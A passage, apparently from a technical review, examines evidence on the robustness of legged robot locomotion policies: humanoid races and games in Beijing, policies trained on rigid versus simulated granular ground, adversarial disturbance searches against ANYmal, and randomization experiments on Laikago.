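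The 2025 and 2026 races are harder to compare because people steered many of the robots. In 2025 they steered most of them. In 2026, 38% of the teams entered robots that steered themselves, according to the Beijing government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). Li (2026) reports that the organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 and allowed people to intervene with the others in four kinds of situation. The first robot across the line was remote-controlled and took 48 minutes 19 seconds. The multiplier raised its time to 57 minutes 59 seconds, so it lost to a robot that steered itself.

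Steering is separate from balancing, so a robot that runs into a barricade may have an excellent walking policy but a poor navigation program or an operator who reacted late. A head that comes off is a mechanical failure, and a robot that stops may have overheated. Entrants also used different training methods. Races therefore give a better idea than films of how often complete robots fail, but a worse idea of why, and they can't be used to estimate the failure rate of policies trained in randomized simulation.

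The 2025 race course had gravel, grass and slopes of nine degrees, and the 2026 course had manhole covers, sharp bends and a mix of hard and soft surfaces. Teams had every reason to prepare for such ground. Finishing shows that their preparation worked over a demanding 21 kilometres, but it does not show that a robot can cope with conditions absent from its training.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

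The first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, had 26 events, including football, running and boxing. According to AP's *Photos of Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games show how a human touch* (2025), there were 280 teams with more than 500 robots, some of which toppled, crashed or collapsed and needed people's help. A year later there were 666 teams with 2,056 robots, according to *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026). The best time for 100 metres fell from 21.50 to 8.64 seconds, and the best standing high jump rose from 0.96 to 3.40 metres.

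Reliability again improved less visibly than the records. Only one team completed the 4×100-metre relay in 2026. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) describes robots that collapsed as the starting pistol fired and others that could not brake and hit the wall behind the finish. Palhares (2026), in *Jogos Humanoides têm desmaio de robô no pingue-pongue, capote na corrida*, also reports a running robot that people had to carry away and a table-tennis robot that collapsed onto the table.

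Zhang and colleagues report 1,301 matches at the 2026 Games, but the coverage doesn't give the number in which a robot fell. The public could watch every attempt, but most people saw only a selection, as they do with company films. This selection favours extremes because journalists report spectacular falls as readily as records and ignore uneventful races.

The engineers involved give several causes for the failures. Tang Jian, technical head of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, told Yicai Global that motion control becomes extremely hard at high speed and that a robot can lose its balance on a bend. Competition encourages teams to run their robots close to the limit of what they can control, so a robot that falls in a sprint might be steady at walking pace. Li Delong, who works on motion control at Unitree, attributed most failures on the obstacle course to balance and coordination,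 which the policy controls. He added that success also depends on perception, decision-making and reliable hardware.

Table tennis came closest to a controlled comparison. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* that all 12 teams used the same model of robot, without remote control or preset movements. Differences between the teams' results therefore came mostly from their software, though a faulty part could still have caused any single collapse.

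A robot that recovers quickly from a fall may have been trained to do so. Guo Yijie, who leads development of Tiangong Ultra, told reporters Zhang and Chen that getting up again is part of the robots' training, which uses recordings of human movement. In the fighting events, the reporters saw some robots with broken arms and legs get up and carry on. This resembles what Skild AI's films show, except that it happened in public and nobody had planned the damage. But the reporters did not count how many damaged robots stayed down, and they don't describe what those robots' training had included.

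## Running on sand with policies trained on hard ground

It is hard to tell from a race why a robot fell. Running on sand is easier to study because physicists have measured how sand resists a foot. Unlike rigid simulated ground, sand also gives way underfoot and stays dented. Several studies have compared policies trained on hard ground with policies trained on simulated soft ground.

### How sand resists a foot

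A hard floor stops a foot at the surface. Sand stops it only after it has sunk some way, because grains resist more the deeper the foot goes. They also resist more the faster it moves, since it has to push them out of its path. Aguilar and Goldman (2015), in *Robophysical study of jumping dynamics on granular media*, start from a standard formula for this:

resistance = k × depth + α × speed²,

where k describes how hard the grains are to penetrate and α how strongly they resist being set in motion. Doubling the foot's speed quadruples the second term.

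They then tested a simple robot, made of a motor and a spring above a flat foot, by having it jump on a bed of poppy seeds, a laboratory stand-in for sand. The formula turned out to be incomplete. High-speed film showed a cone of grains packing solid under the foot and moving down with it. This cone could weigh more than four times as much as the foot, and the leg had to accelerate both. The resistance also changed when the foot landed again in grains disturbed by earlier steps.

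Loose ground can reverse what works on a hard floor. On a hard floor, a small hop just before the main push takes the robot higher than a single push. On loosely packed grains, the same sequence took it less high than a single push. A short pause between the hop and the push restored the advantage, because it gave the grains time to settle into a firmer base. A policy trained on a hard floor could therefore learn the wrong timing for sand.

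Walking robots have a similar problem. Li, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitive dependence of the motion of a legged robot on granular media*, tested SandBot, a 2.3-kilogram robot with six C-shaped legs that rotate like wheels. Settings tuned for hard ground gave it about 60 centimetres per second there and about 2 on poppy seeds. New settings raised its top speed on the seeds to 30. In their model, a leg sinks to

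depth = (m/k) × (g + Rω/Δt),

where m is the mass each leg supports, g is gravity, R is the leg's radius, ω is how fast it turns, and Δt is the time the leg and the grains take to bring the body up to speed. With the average values that Li and colleagues fitted, a very slow leg sinks 3.8 centimetres. At 2.5 turns a second it sinks 4.3 centimetres, which shortens each step from 4.6 to 2.9 centimetres. At about four turns a second, the step length reaches zero and the robot can only paddle.

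How tightly the grains are packed matters as much as speed. With its legs turning at a fixed rate, SandBot moved at about 20 centimetres per second on closely packed seeds but only about 2 on seeds packed 5% more loosely. Sand therefore covers a wide range of conditions, and success on one beach may not carry over to the next. However, SandBot followed a fixed program, so its failures don't show that a policy with memory would also fail.

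### Simulated sand for a running quadruped

Choi, Ji and colleagues put much of this physics into a simulator in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain* (2023). In their contact model, a foot pressing down meets a growing cone of packed grains, as in the jumping experiments. A foot sliding sideways meets resistance that rises with its depth and the distance it has moved. A rising foot gets no push, because sand doesn't spring back. The model's settings range from soft sand to firm ground, and the policy infers the type of ground from the robot's own motion.

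*Soft Contact Model for Robust Locomotion of Legged Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot using the resulting policy ran at 3.03 metres per second on beach sand and trotted across an air mattress. Its speed on sand was about nine times ANYmal's walking speed in mud.

Choi and colleagues argue that learned controllers are generally ineffective outside their training data, so a policy for soft ground must be trained on simulated soft ground. The reports of ANYmal in mud and snow seem to contradict this, since it was trained only on rigid ground. The roboticist Jemin Hwangbo co-wrote both papers, so the two positions don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

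Lee, Kim and colleagues compare the two results and suggest that randomization helps less when real conditions fall outside the range of training, especially on ground where contact works differently. This is plausible, but ANYmal crossed mud, where contact also works differently from contact with a rigid floor. The policy of Choi and colleagues also worked on an air mattress, which pushes back against a rising foot, an effect missing from the simulated sand it trained on. The argument of Lee, Kim and colleagues is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may hold for fast running.

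Lee, Kim and colleagues built a springier ground model for that kind of surface and tested it only in simulation. They report that their policy also walks on rigid ground "without explicit training". But they trained it on the simulator's ordinary hard ground for the first 4,000 of 20,000 rounds and phased that ground out over the next 3,000, so hard ground was not absent from training in any of the senses used for other claims.

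### A humanoid on dry sand and basalt

The most direct test of hard-ground training on sand comes from Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*. They trained policies for Unitree's G1 humanoid on rigid ground and on simulated grains, then ran both kinds on the real robot. Their ground model, resistive force theory, divides the sole into small patches and adds up the force on those below the surface:

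force = Σ (c × depth × area),

where c depends on the density and internal friction of the grains, the tilt of the patch and the direction in which it moves.

This formula depends on the direction of movement but not on the speed. The simulated sand therefore lacked both the moving cone and the speed-squared term that Aguilar and Goldman describe. Policies trained on it still ran on real sand at a commanded 2.5 metres per second, tolerating the physics that the simulation left out.

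Kamohara and colleagues first tested the policies in a more detailed simulator, which treats sand as a flowing material. They ran 100 episodes on each kind of ground, at commanded speeds of 1.0 to 2.5 metres per second. An episode failed if the robot fell, tilted too far or took more than ten seconds to finish. The policies trained on grains succeeded every time. The policy trained on rigid ground did well on one simulated surface and failed completely on the other two, but its results on the real robot looked quite different:

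| Ground | Hard-ground policy in simulation | Hard-ground policy on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Basalt | 98% success | Lost its balance at every speed from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s |
| Dry sand | 0% | Accurate up to 1.0 m/s, poor at 1.5 m/s, failed above that |
| Poppy seeds | 0% | Not tested |

The real dry sand was a beach volleyball court. On both real surfaces, the policies trained on grains stayed up at all five speeds.

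Kamohara and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran at each speed. If they ran only one, the hard-ground policy failed all five trials on basalt and each grain-trained policy succeeded in all five, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The speed limit on dry sand would be much less certain, because it would rest on two failures. If speed made no difference, two failures in five trials would fall on the two highest speeds 10% of the time.

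Basalt was the easiest ground in the simulator but the most difficult outdoors for the hard-ground policy. Kamohara and colleagues explain that the real basalt was rougher and less uniform than the volleyball court, and blame the combination of slipping grains and uneven ground. A rigid simulator can represent uneven ground. ANYmal's policy was trained on hills, blocks and stairs, whereas *GM-Loco* describes no uneven training ground and leaves slopes and waves to future work. The failures on basalt may therefore be due as much to training on flat ground as to training on hard ground.

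The researchers' best policy estimates the stiffness of the ground from recent motion. They also trained a simpler policy on simulated grains without that estimate, and it too succeeded at all speeds on both surfaces. The simpler policy differs from the hard-ground policy mainly in the contact model, so the comparison between these two is well controlled. Training on simulated grains therefore helped this robot even without the stiffness estimate.

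A policy trained on simulated sand may still fail on more difficult sand if the model used in training was too simple. In another simulated test, the robot had to walk through 30 centimetres of deep sand with little friction between the grains. The policy trained with the three-dimensional force model succeeded in 85% of runs. Policies trained with two simpler models succeeded in 3% and 8%, although they never failed when walking in circles on simulated poppy seeds. The test somewhat favoured the first policy, because the coefficients of its force model come from simulations of the same type as the test.

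### A sole divided into 154 parts

Choi and colleagues assume that a foot presses evenly on the ground. That is reasonable for a quadruped's small foot, but a two-legged robot's heel can sink while its toe stays near the surface. *MILD* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each sole into 154 elements about two centimetres across, each with its own cone of packed grains. Its model includes the speed and the growing mass of moving grains, which *GM-Loco* leaves out. During training, the program varied the stiffness of the grains, how loosely they were packed and how the cones grew.

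The policy was tested on the SA01, a two-legged robot made by EngineAI. The robot completed ten walking cycles, forwards and backwards, at 1.2 metres per second without failing on each of seven surfaces: a hard floor, rubber tiles, three foams of different density, grass and sand. With no failures in ten cycles on sand, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per cycle is 26%. Pooling all 70 cycles lowers the bound to about 4%, but only for this mixture of surfaces, most of which are manufactured and uniform.

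For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran controllers trained with other contact models, including rigid ground, on one of the foams. With these controllers, the robots lifted their feet too little, then lost their balance or drove a joint to its limit. The new policy raised its feet higher on softer surfaces, which plausibly explains the difference. *GM-Loco* reports the same response in simulation, where its best policy increased the height of the swinging foot from 9 to as much as 16 centimetres as the ground became softer.

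Luo and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed, and they don't report running these baselines on sand. Their hardware tests therefore show that a policy trained on simulated grains can walk on sand, but they don't show that a policy trained on hard ground would have fallen there.

### Loose sand that was absent from training

*Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that a humanoid can walk on sand after training on hard ground. The robot, Digit, is about 1.6 metres tall and weighs about 45 kilograms. Its blind policy first learned to imitate recordings of people and simulated robots walking on flat ground, then practised by reinforcement learning on simulated slopes, hills, bumps and obstacles. All of this ground was rigid, and the researchers name loose sand among the surfaces the policy had not encountered.

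The researchers recorded the angle of the robot's hip joint and the torque of its motor over a walking cycle, once on a hard trail and once on sand. The hip moved the same way on both, but the motor worked harder on sand, so the robot kept its normal stride against greater resistance. Ordinary joint feedback may partly explain this.

Radosavovic and colleagues don't report the number of attempts on sand, the success rate, the distance or the speed, so their result shows only that such a policy can walk on loose sand. The robot also completed five hikes totalling 4.3 miles (6.9 kilometres), partly through mud and water, but they don't say whether it fell. They repeated their comparisons with an older policy 256 times per condition, all in simulation.

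The simulated ground may also not have been completely rigid. The randomized quantities include a "time constant", scaled between 0.2 and 5 times its normal value, and a "damping ratio". In MuJoCo, the simulator they used, settings with these names make contacts softer or springier. If the program varied those settings, the ground gave way slightly in some runs, though it still sprang back and never kept a footprint.

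Luo and colleagues later ran this method on their own robot to compare it with *MILD*. On the real robot, it used 28% to 54% more energy than *MILD* over the same distance, depending on speed. They call *MILD*'s advantage "overwhelming", but the robot evidently walked with the older method at all four speeds, up to 1.2 metres per second, and in simulation that method kept to a commanded 0.6 metres per second slightly better than *MILD* did. They don't state which surface the energy figures come from. On this evidence, hard-ground training made walking less efficient but still possible.

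### Whether slow walking explains the difference

One way to reconcile these reports is that slow walking tolerates soft ground, while running, jumping and narrow feet do not. The physics makes this reasonable, since grains resist a fast foot more and a fast robot has less time to correct a slip. The speeds fit too, up to a point:

| Robot trained on hard ground | Surface | Speed (m/s) | Result |
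|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Mud | 0.34 | No failures |
| A1 | Sand | Up to 0.35 in training | No failures |
| Digit | Loose sand | Up to 1.0 in training | Walked |
| G1 | Dry sand | 0.5 and 1.0 | Walked accurately |
| G1 | Dry sand | 2.0 and 2.5 | Failed |
| G1 | Basalt | 0.5 to 2.5 | Failed at every speed |

Most of these rows differ in robot, training and ground as well as speed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of speed. The best evidence is the G1 on dry sand, where only the commanded speed changed. SandBot's steps shortened as its legs turned faster, which supports the same conclusion. That experiment controlled the ground far more carefully but didn't use a learned policy.

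Fast quadrupeds also lose performance on soft ground. *TransCurriculum* (2026) reports that a policy trained with its method ran a Go1 robot at 4.1 metres per second on carpet, with a 90% success rate, but at 1.8 metres per second on grass, with 70%. The robot did worse on broken rocks, which don't yield like sand, reaching 1.5 metres per second with 50% success. At running speed, loose or uneven footing may be as serious a problem as softness.

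In other tests, going slowly was not enough. With its hard-ground policy, the G1 lost its balance on basalt even at 0.5 metres per second. At the same speed, a G1 whose policy had no estimate of the ground's stiffness dragged its feet and lost its balance when it walked onto a pile of loosely packed sand. The A1 that Smith and colleagues trained to step sideways on flat ground had similar trouble on memory foam.

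In *Riding the Wave*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an even slower task by commanding a MagicBot Z1 humanoid only to stand on a trampoline. With a policy trained on rigid ground, the robot fell after 9.1 seconds. It also fell in both attempts to step onto the trampoline from a platform. With a policy trained on a simulated elastic membrane, it stayed up for 657.5 seconds over three sessions, although people pushed and kicked it. A trampoline returns energy that sand would absorb, so these results don't predict what happens on a beach, but they show that a hard-ground policy can fail on a soft surface even when the robot hardly moves.

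In the trampoline experiment, randomizing the parameters of the wrong kind of ground did not make up for missing physics. Zhu and colleagues kept the stiffness of their simulated membrane fixed, but they also trained three policies on a fixed plane whose contact softness varied at random, much as Digit's may have done. These three stood successfully in an average of only 8% of simulated trials on the membrane, and the one tried on the real trampoline fell. High scores in simulation did not reliably predict success on the real trampoline either. Policies trained on two other kinds of moving surface averaged 99.3% on the simulated membrane, but the researchers tried one of each kind on the real trampoline and both fell within 21 seconds. They ran very few real trials with any of these baselines.

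The evidence on jumping comes from simulation and from the small jumping robot. Kamohara and colleagues show a simulated G1 whose feet slip before take-off, spoiling the jump, when it uses the policy trained on hard ground. With the policy trained on grains, it completes the jump. They give no success rates for either policy.

The claim about narrow feet has the least support. A smaller foot puts the same weight on less ground, so it should sink further. In a simple model where force equals resistance times depth times area, halving the area doubles the depth. But ANYmal and the A1 walked through mud and sand on small feet, while the G1 fell on basalt despite its long soles. ANYmal and the A1 also have four legs, which make it easier to recover when a foot sinks, so comparing them with the G1 can't show how much the feet mattered. None of these studies varied foot size on the same robot with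 the same policy.

The reports do not compare a hard-ground policy as well prepared as ANYmal's, with uneven training ground and a memory, to an otherwise identical policy trained on simulated grains. Both would have to run on the same sand at several speeds, with the sand raked or repacked between trials so that old footprints don't affect the result. Ten trials per policy at each of five speeds would take 100 runs. *GM-Loco* tested the right speeds and kind of ground, but its hard-ground policy had neither the varied training terrain nor the memory that Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues credited for ANYmal's success.

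## A search for small disturbances that make a field-tested policy fall

Robots fell on basalt and on the trampoline because the ground differed from the ground they had trained on. A robot can also lose its balance on an ordinary flat floor if several small disturbances come in an unlucky order. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports such sequences for the ANYmal policy that had hiked up the Etzel and competed in the DARPA final without a recorded fall. Takahiro Miki and Joonho Lee, who led the reports on ANYmal's two policies, both took part in the study, so a badly configured robot is unlikely to explain the falls.

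### How the search works

In an adversarial test, an algorithm searches for the disturbances most likely to make a policy fail. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the search. They kept the walking policy fixed and trained a second policy, the adversary, to disturb it. The adversary receives the same readings as the walking policy and chooses a new disturbance at every control step. Its training maximizes

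E[ Σ γ^t × (extra reward − alive) ] − λ × L,

where "alive" is 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary scores best when the robot falls early. The factor γ gives later steps less weight. The extra reward is for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors, which guides learning before the first fall. L limits how sharply the disturbance can change when the readings change slightly. Without this last term, the adversary learned to flip between the largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors rarely do.

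The adversary has to be rewarded explicitly for making the robot fall. When Shi and colleagues instead rewarded it for lowering the walking policy's score, it never toppled the robot. They explain that such an adversary mainly makes the robot walk badly, for example at the wrong speed.

Any robot falls if something hits it hard enough, so the result depends on the limits the researchers set. They chose them from field experience and tested two different policies:

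| Disturbance | Simple policy | Competition policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal push on the body | Up to 100 N along each axis | None |
| Force on the feet | None | Up to 15 N along each axis |
| Error in the sensed tilt and heading | None | Up to 3° |
| Commanded speed | Fixed at 0.4 m/s forwards | Up to 0.5 m/s in any direction |
| Commanded turning rate | None | Up to 0.5 rad/s |

For a robot of about 50 kilograms, 100 newtons is a fifth of its weight and 15 newtons is 3%. The researchers left out joint sensor errors because modern joint sensors are very accurate. In the search against the competition policy, no disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a false tilt of 3° takes at least 0.2 seconds to build up.

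### A simple policy that passed 1,000 push tests

The first target was a small blind network that uses only the current readings and has no memory. In simulation, it walked forwards on flat ground while Shi and colleagues applied four standard tests:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
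- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. With pushes from the same range, the adversary made the robot fall every time.

By the formula for a clean record, 1,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the 1,000 trials were divided equally among the four tests, the bound for each is 1.2%. Both bounds hold only for pushes drawn in the same way as those in the tests.

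The adversary's pushes were no stronger, so the difference must come from their order and timing. Suppose a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each from the correct quadrant. Pushes in random directions would do this about once in a million attempts (4^10 is 1,048,576), so 1,000 trials would almost certainly miss it. A test that holds each push for two seconds could never produce a quick sequence of this kind. More trials would lower the bound without making the test better at finding this weakness.

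Shi and colleagues did not test random pushes that changed as fast as the adversary's, so part of the gap may come from how fast the pushes changed. They trained another policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. An adversary with the same maximum force still toppled this policy, though the policy withstood stronger adversarial pushes than one trained without random pushes.

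### One hundred people with joysticks

People often test a robot by shoving it, and an experienced person might find weaknesses that random pushes miss. To check this, the researchers asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated robot running the simple policy. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes with joysticks that could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each axis and change the commanded sideways speed and turning rate. Three volunteers made the robot fall.

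The researchers trained a separate adversary for this comparison. To make the comparison fairer, they withheld the joint readings, which the volunteers could not see on the screen, and limited the adversary to five changes a second. It toppled the robot after 1.38 seconds on average, enough time for about seven changes. The three volunteers who succeeded averaged 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds.

The comparison still favours the adversary, which trained for hundreds of rounds while each person had five minutes. More volunteers might have succeeded with a day's practice, but informal tests of robots are usually short too. At a success rate of 3%, it would take about 98 such testers to have a 95% chance that at least one finds the weakness. The exact 95% interval for three in 100 is 0.6% to 8.5%, so even at the upper end a single tester would usually miss it.

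According to Shi and colleagues, this policy had not trained with random pushes, yet it passed the standard tests and most of the human ones. These tests therefore could not have distinguished it from a much better prepared policy. A robot hand that carries on after someone pokes it with a toy giraffe, or a humanoid that carries on after someone kicks it in a film, shows that its policy can cope with that kind of contact. This is weak evidence about other contacts of the same strength, because people try few combinations and probably repeat the ones that come naturally.

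### Three degrees of error on a flat floor

The second target, the policy of Miki and colleagues, was much harder to topple. Unlike the simple policy, it has a memory, and it was trained with noise and pushes. In simulation, Shi and colleagues trained adversaries to use one, two or all three types of disturbance: changing commands, errors in the sensed orientation, and forces on the feet. No single type caused a fall within the limits, but every pair did, as did all three together.

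This fits what engineers have seen in real falls. *SafeFall* (2025) identifies six main causes of falls in experiments with a humanoid and reports that they rarely occur alone. For example, a sensor may drift while something pushes the robot, or a foot may slip during a delay in control. Tests that apply one disturbance at a time, as ordinary push tests do, can miss such combinations even if the robot passes every test.

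Forces on the feet are hard to reproduce exactly on a real robot, but software can feed it false orientation readings and changing commands. When the researchers did this with orientation errors of up to 3°, the real ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground much as the simulated one had. They stopped the test before the robot hit the floor to avoid damage. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality.

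The researchers do not say how many times they ran the real test, so the success at 2° is less certain than the failure at 3°. They describe the 2° test as a scaled-down version of the attack. A new adversary trained for errors of that size might have found a different sequence that worked, but they do not report training one. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, and they acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

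In simulation, the adversary used uneven ground to make the robot fall. It steered and turned the robot to the edge of a staircase before toppling it, whereas on a flat floor it began the attack immediately. By changing the extra rewards, the researchers also found sequences that drove the robot's body into its own front leg or overloaded a knee motor.

Controllers that aren't learned can have such weaknesses too. Using the same limits on commands and orientation errors, Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated A1 whose controller plans its movements from equations. Their results are therefore a poor argument for returning to such controllers.

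### How likely such a sequence is in use

One objection is that the worst case may be too rare to matter much to someone who wants to inspect a tunnel. Shi and colleagues themselves write that failures of this policy "are rare in the real world". The adversary chooses each disturbance based on the robot's current state. Natural errors aren't timed to make the robot fall, and an operator or navigation program rarely reverses its commands several times in a few seconds.

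The size of the errors, however, is realistic. The researchers compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements as it walked on a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3°. They add that such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground, or when the robot is pushed. Large errors are therefore more likely when the robot is already struggling to balance.

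Neither argument establishes how often such falls happen. The search showed that a dangerous sequence exists within realistic limits but did not measure how often one occurs. Even a very rare sequence could matter over a long working life. The robot takes about 180,000 control steps an hour. If a dangerous sequence began by chance at one step in a million, the robot would fall about once every five and a half hours of walking. It would still have a better than even chance of walking for three hours without a fall, about the combined walking time of the Etzel hike and the DARPA final. The field record and the adversarial test are therefore compatible, and the true rate of such falls could be much lower than in this example.

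Which result matters more depends on the use. A company with one robot on a quiet site can repair it after an occasional fall and mainly needs to know how often it typically falls. A company with thousands of robots near people also needs to know about rare failures, because its fleet will meet conditions that one robot might not meet in years. Someone who deliberately altered a robot's commands or sensor readings would also make the worst case much more likely.

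### Retraining with the disturbances found

Shi and colleagues then trained the competition policy further in simulation. Each simulated robot had a 5% chance of being disturbed by the adversary instead of by ordinary random disturbances. They kept this chance low because too many induced falls can make a policy overcautious. Afterwards they trained new adversaries against the improved policy, with orientation errors of up to 5°. None made the robot fall in simulation or in the real world, even though an operator also disturbed the real robot.

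The retrained policy also did better on surfaces that the search had not included. In indoor tests on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. The adversary had produced only false readings, commands and small forces on the feet, so training had still not included a mattress. The policy may have learned a more general way of recovering when its feet or sensors behave unexpectedly.

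The comparison comes from photographs and film. Lee and colleagues had shown the older blind policy crossing a wet whiteboard, so ANYmal succeeds on this surface in one report and fails in the other, and neither report gives the number of attempts. The researchers call the later tests perturbation experiments but don't state whether anyone also pushed the robot. They also don't report a comparison policy trained for the same extra time with ordinary randomization, so some of the improvement could come from the longer training.

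Retraining did not make the robot noticeably worse at ordinary walking. On four types of terrain, its average error in speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether retraining removes only the weakness that the search has found. They trained the simple policy with random pushes mainly from the front and back. The first adversary toppled the robot with pushes to the left. After retraining, the policy resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still weak against pushes to the right. A second round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides. Passing a test after one round of retraining is therefore good evidence that the known weakness has been repaired, but weaker evidence that the policy has no others.

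### Searches against newer policies

Adversarial tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that policies trained only with randomization still fail when an algorithm chooses the disturbances. The clearest example is *Keep On Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested policies for Unitree's G1 humanoid in simulation. The adversary also has to choose when to act, because each intervention lowers its score. In an earlier version, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), the adversary can change the robot's sensor readings and terrain map, the policy's output, the settings of the joint controllers, and the joint torques.

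Random and searched-for disturbances had the same limits, which makes the comparison fairer than most:

| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under searched-for disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Training against the adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Randomization raised the success rate by 17 percentage points under random disturbances and made no difference under those found by search. The adversary needed few interventions. In one sequence it did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then acted a few times as the robot prepared to climb stairs, and the robot fell. The last figure in the table may be too favourable, because Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they trained a new adversary against the finished policy, as Shi and colleagues did.

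They also ran the policies on a real G1, without an adversary, on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. Depending on the ground, the policy trained against an adversary succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials, and the one trained with randomization in 47% to 82%. They describe 50 trials per terrain, but five of the ten published averages are odd percentages, such as 47% and 71%, which 50 trials can't produce. The earlier version gives 20 trials per terrain and figures that fit this number. In that version, the policy trained against an adversary succeeded in 90 of 100 trials overall and the other in 64 of 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Training against an adversary seems to help on ordinary ground too.

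A search can also change the ground instead of the readings. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, built simulated terrain from eight bumps or hollows, each up to 25 centimetres high or deep. Their algorithm varied the shapes and kept the terrains that caused the most trouble in different ways, such as collisions, stumbles or walking off course. It found 1,129 for a simulated ANYmal. The researchers then gave three copies of the policy equal amounts of further training and tested each in 6,000 runs per type of terrain:

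| Further training | Hand-made terrain | Hard random terrain | Searched-for terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made terrain only | 97.1% | 86.5% | 59.8% |
| Half hard random terrain | 97.6% | 95.4% | 87.6% |
| Half searched-for terrain | 98.0% | 97.6% | 91.4% |

A policy with a 97% success rate on the usual test terrain failed in two out of five runs on terrain chosen to make it fail. Unlike the retraining of the competition policy, this experiment had a control. Hard random terrain alone provided 27.8 of the 31.6 percentage points gained on searched-for terrain, so the search was far more useful for finding the weakness than for fixing it.

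Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues warn that some of their terrains may be unrealistic or impossible to cross. On the other hand, they count a run as a failure only if the robot's body hits something, so a robot that stays stuck against an obstacle counts as a success. The search also revealed that Cassie, a two-legged robot, veered to one side on a platform of one particular width, a fault that hand-made tests might have missed.

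Searching can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) limited testing of a four-legged robot to 30 trials, ten random and 20 chosen using earlier results. This method found more varied failures than random sampling did, but a failure meant a large error in following the commanded speed, whether or not the robot fell.

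Many new controllers are still tested only against disturbances that their makers choose in advance. *ADP* (2026) tests a humanoid with sudden pushes from four directions. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 trials of a four-legged robot under each of four disturbances, including a 50-newton push and a sudden loss of friction, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.5% for each. These disturbances were fixed beforehand, like the standard tests that the simple policy passed, although the paper describes them as "rare-event and adversarial disturbances".

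Tests devised by people have become easier to interpret where researchers publish every attempt, though even a complete count covers only the pushes that the testers thought of. *ReLoco* (2026) reports that a real humanoid robot stayed up in 9 of 10 attempts to disturb it while it walked and in 7 of 11 while it ran. In four of the other five attempts, the robot got up and carried on, and a hardware protection event ended the fifth.

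ANYmal's manufacturer has found that a robot can complete nearly every trip on a staircase and still hit the stairs often. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) ran the company's stair-climbing policy up and down a fixed staircase 50 times. The robot completed 49 trips but hit its lower legs on the stairs in 33. They then trained a policy with a method that predicts which simulated conditions will lead to dangerous contact and uses those more often in training. With this policy, the robot completed all 50 trips without such a collision, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the collision rate for that staircase. The tests used no adversary, so the results describe typical use rather than the worst case.

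## Whether randomization caused the robustness: the Laikago experiments

The policies for ANYmal, the A1 and OpenAI's robot hand were all trained with randomized physics, and all coped with conditions absent from their training. This doesn't show that randomization was the reason, because other factors could have helped. The A1's policy, for example, also had an adaptation module, controlled fairly soft joints and was trained on uneven ground.

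To isolate the effect of randomization, a team needs two policies that differ only in whether they were trained with it. Both must have the same network, reward, joint settings, simulated terrain and amount of training, and both must be tested on the same real robot in a condition absent from their training. Because training results vary by chance, the team also needs several separately trained copies of each policy. If one policy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, the team needs about 32 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

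In 2020, two teams made comparisons of roughly this kind on the same model of robot, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

### Opposite results on the same robot

In *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020) trained Laikago, a four-legged robot from Unitree, to imitate recordings of a dog and hand-made animations. For each of ten skills, they trained three policies with randomized physics and three without, and ran each five times on the real robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, randomization raised the average score for trotting from 0.17 to 0.47 and for pacing from 0.13 to 0.35. It raised the average for every skill, although the randomized policies still tended to fall in the more dynamic ones. In simulation with standard physics, the policies trained without randomization scored slightly higher on every skill.

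Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, then got a Laikago to walk, trot and pace without randomizing the physics at all. Their policy is a small network with no memory. It adds corrections to a crude built-in stepping motion, much as ANYmal's blind policy does. To measure its robustness, they increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds:

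| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added weight | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay in the controls | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
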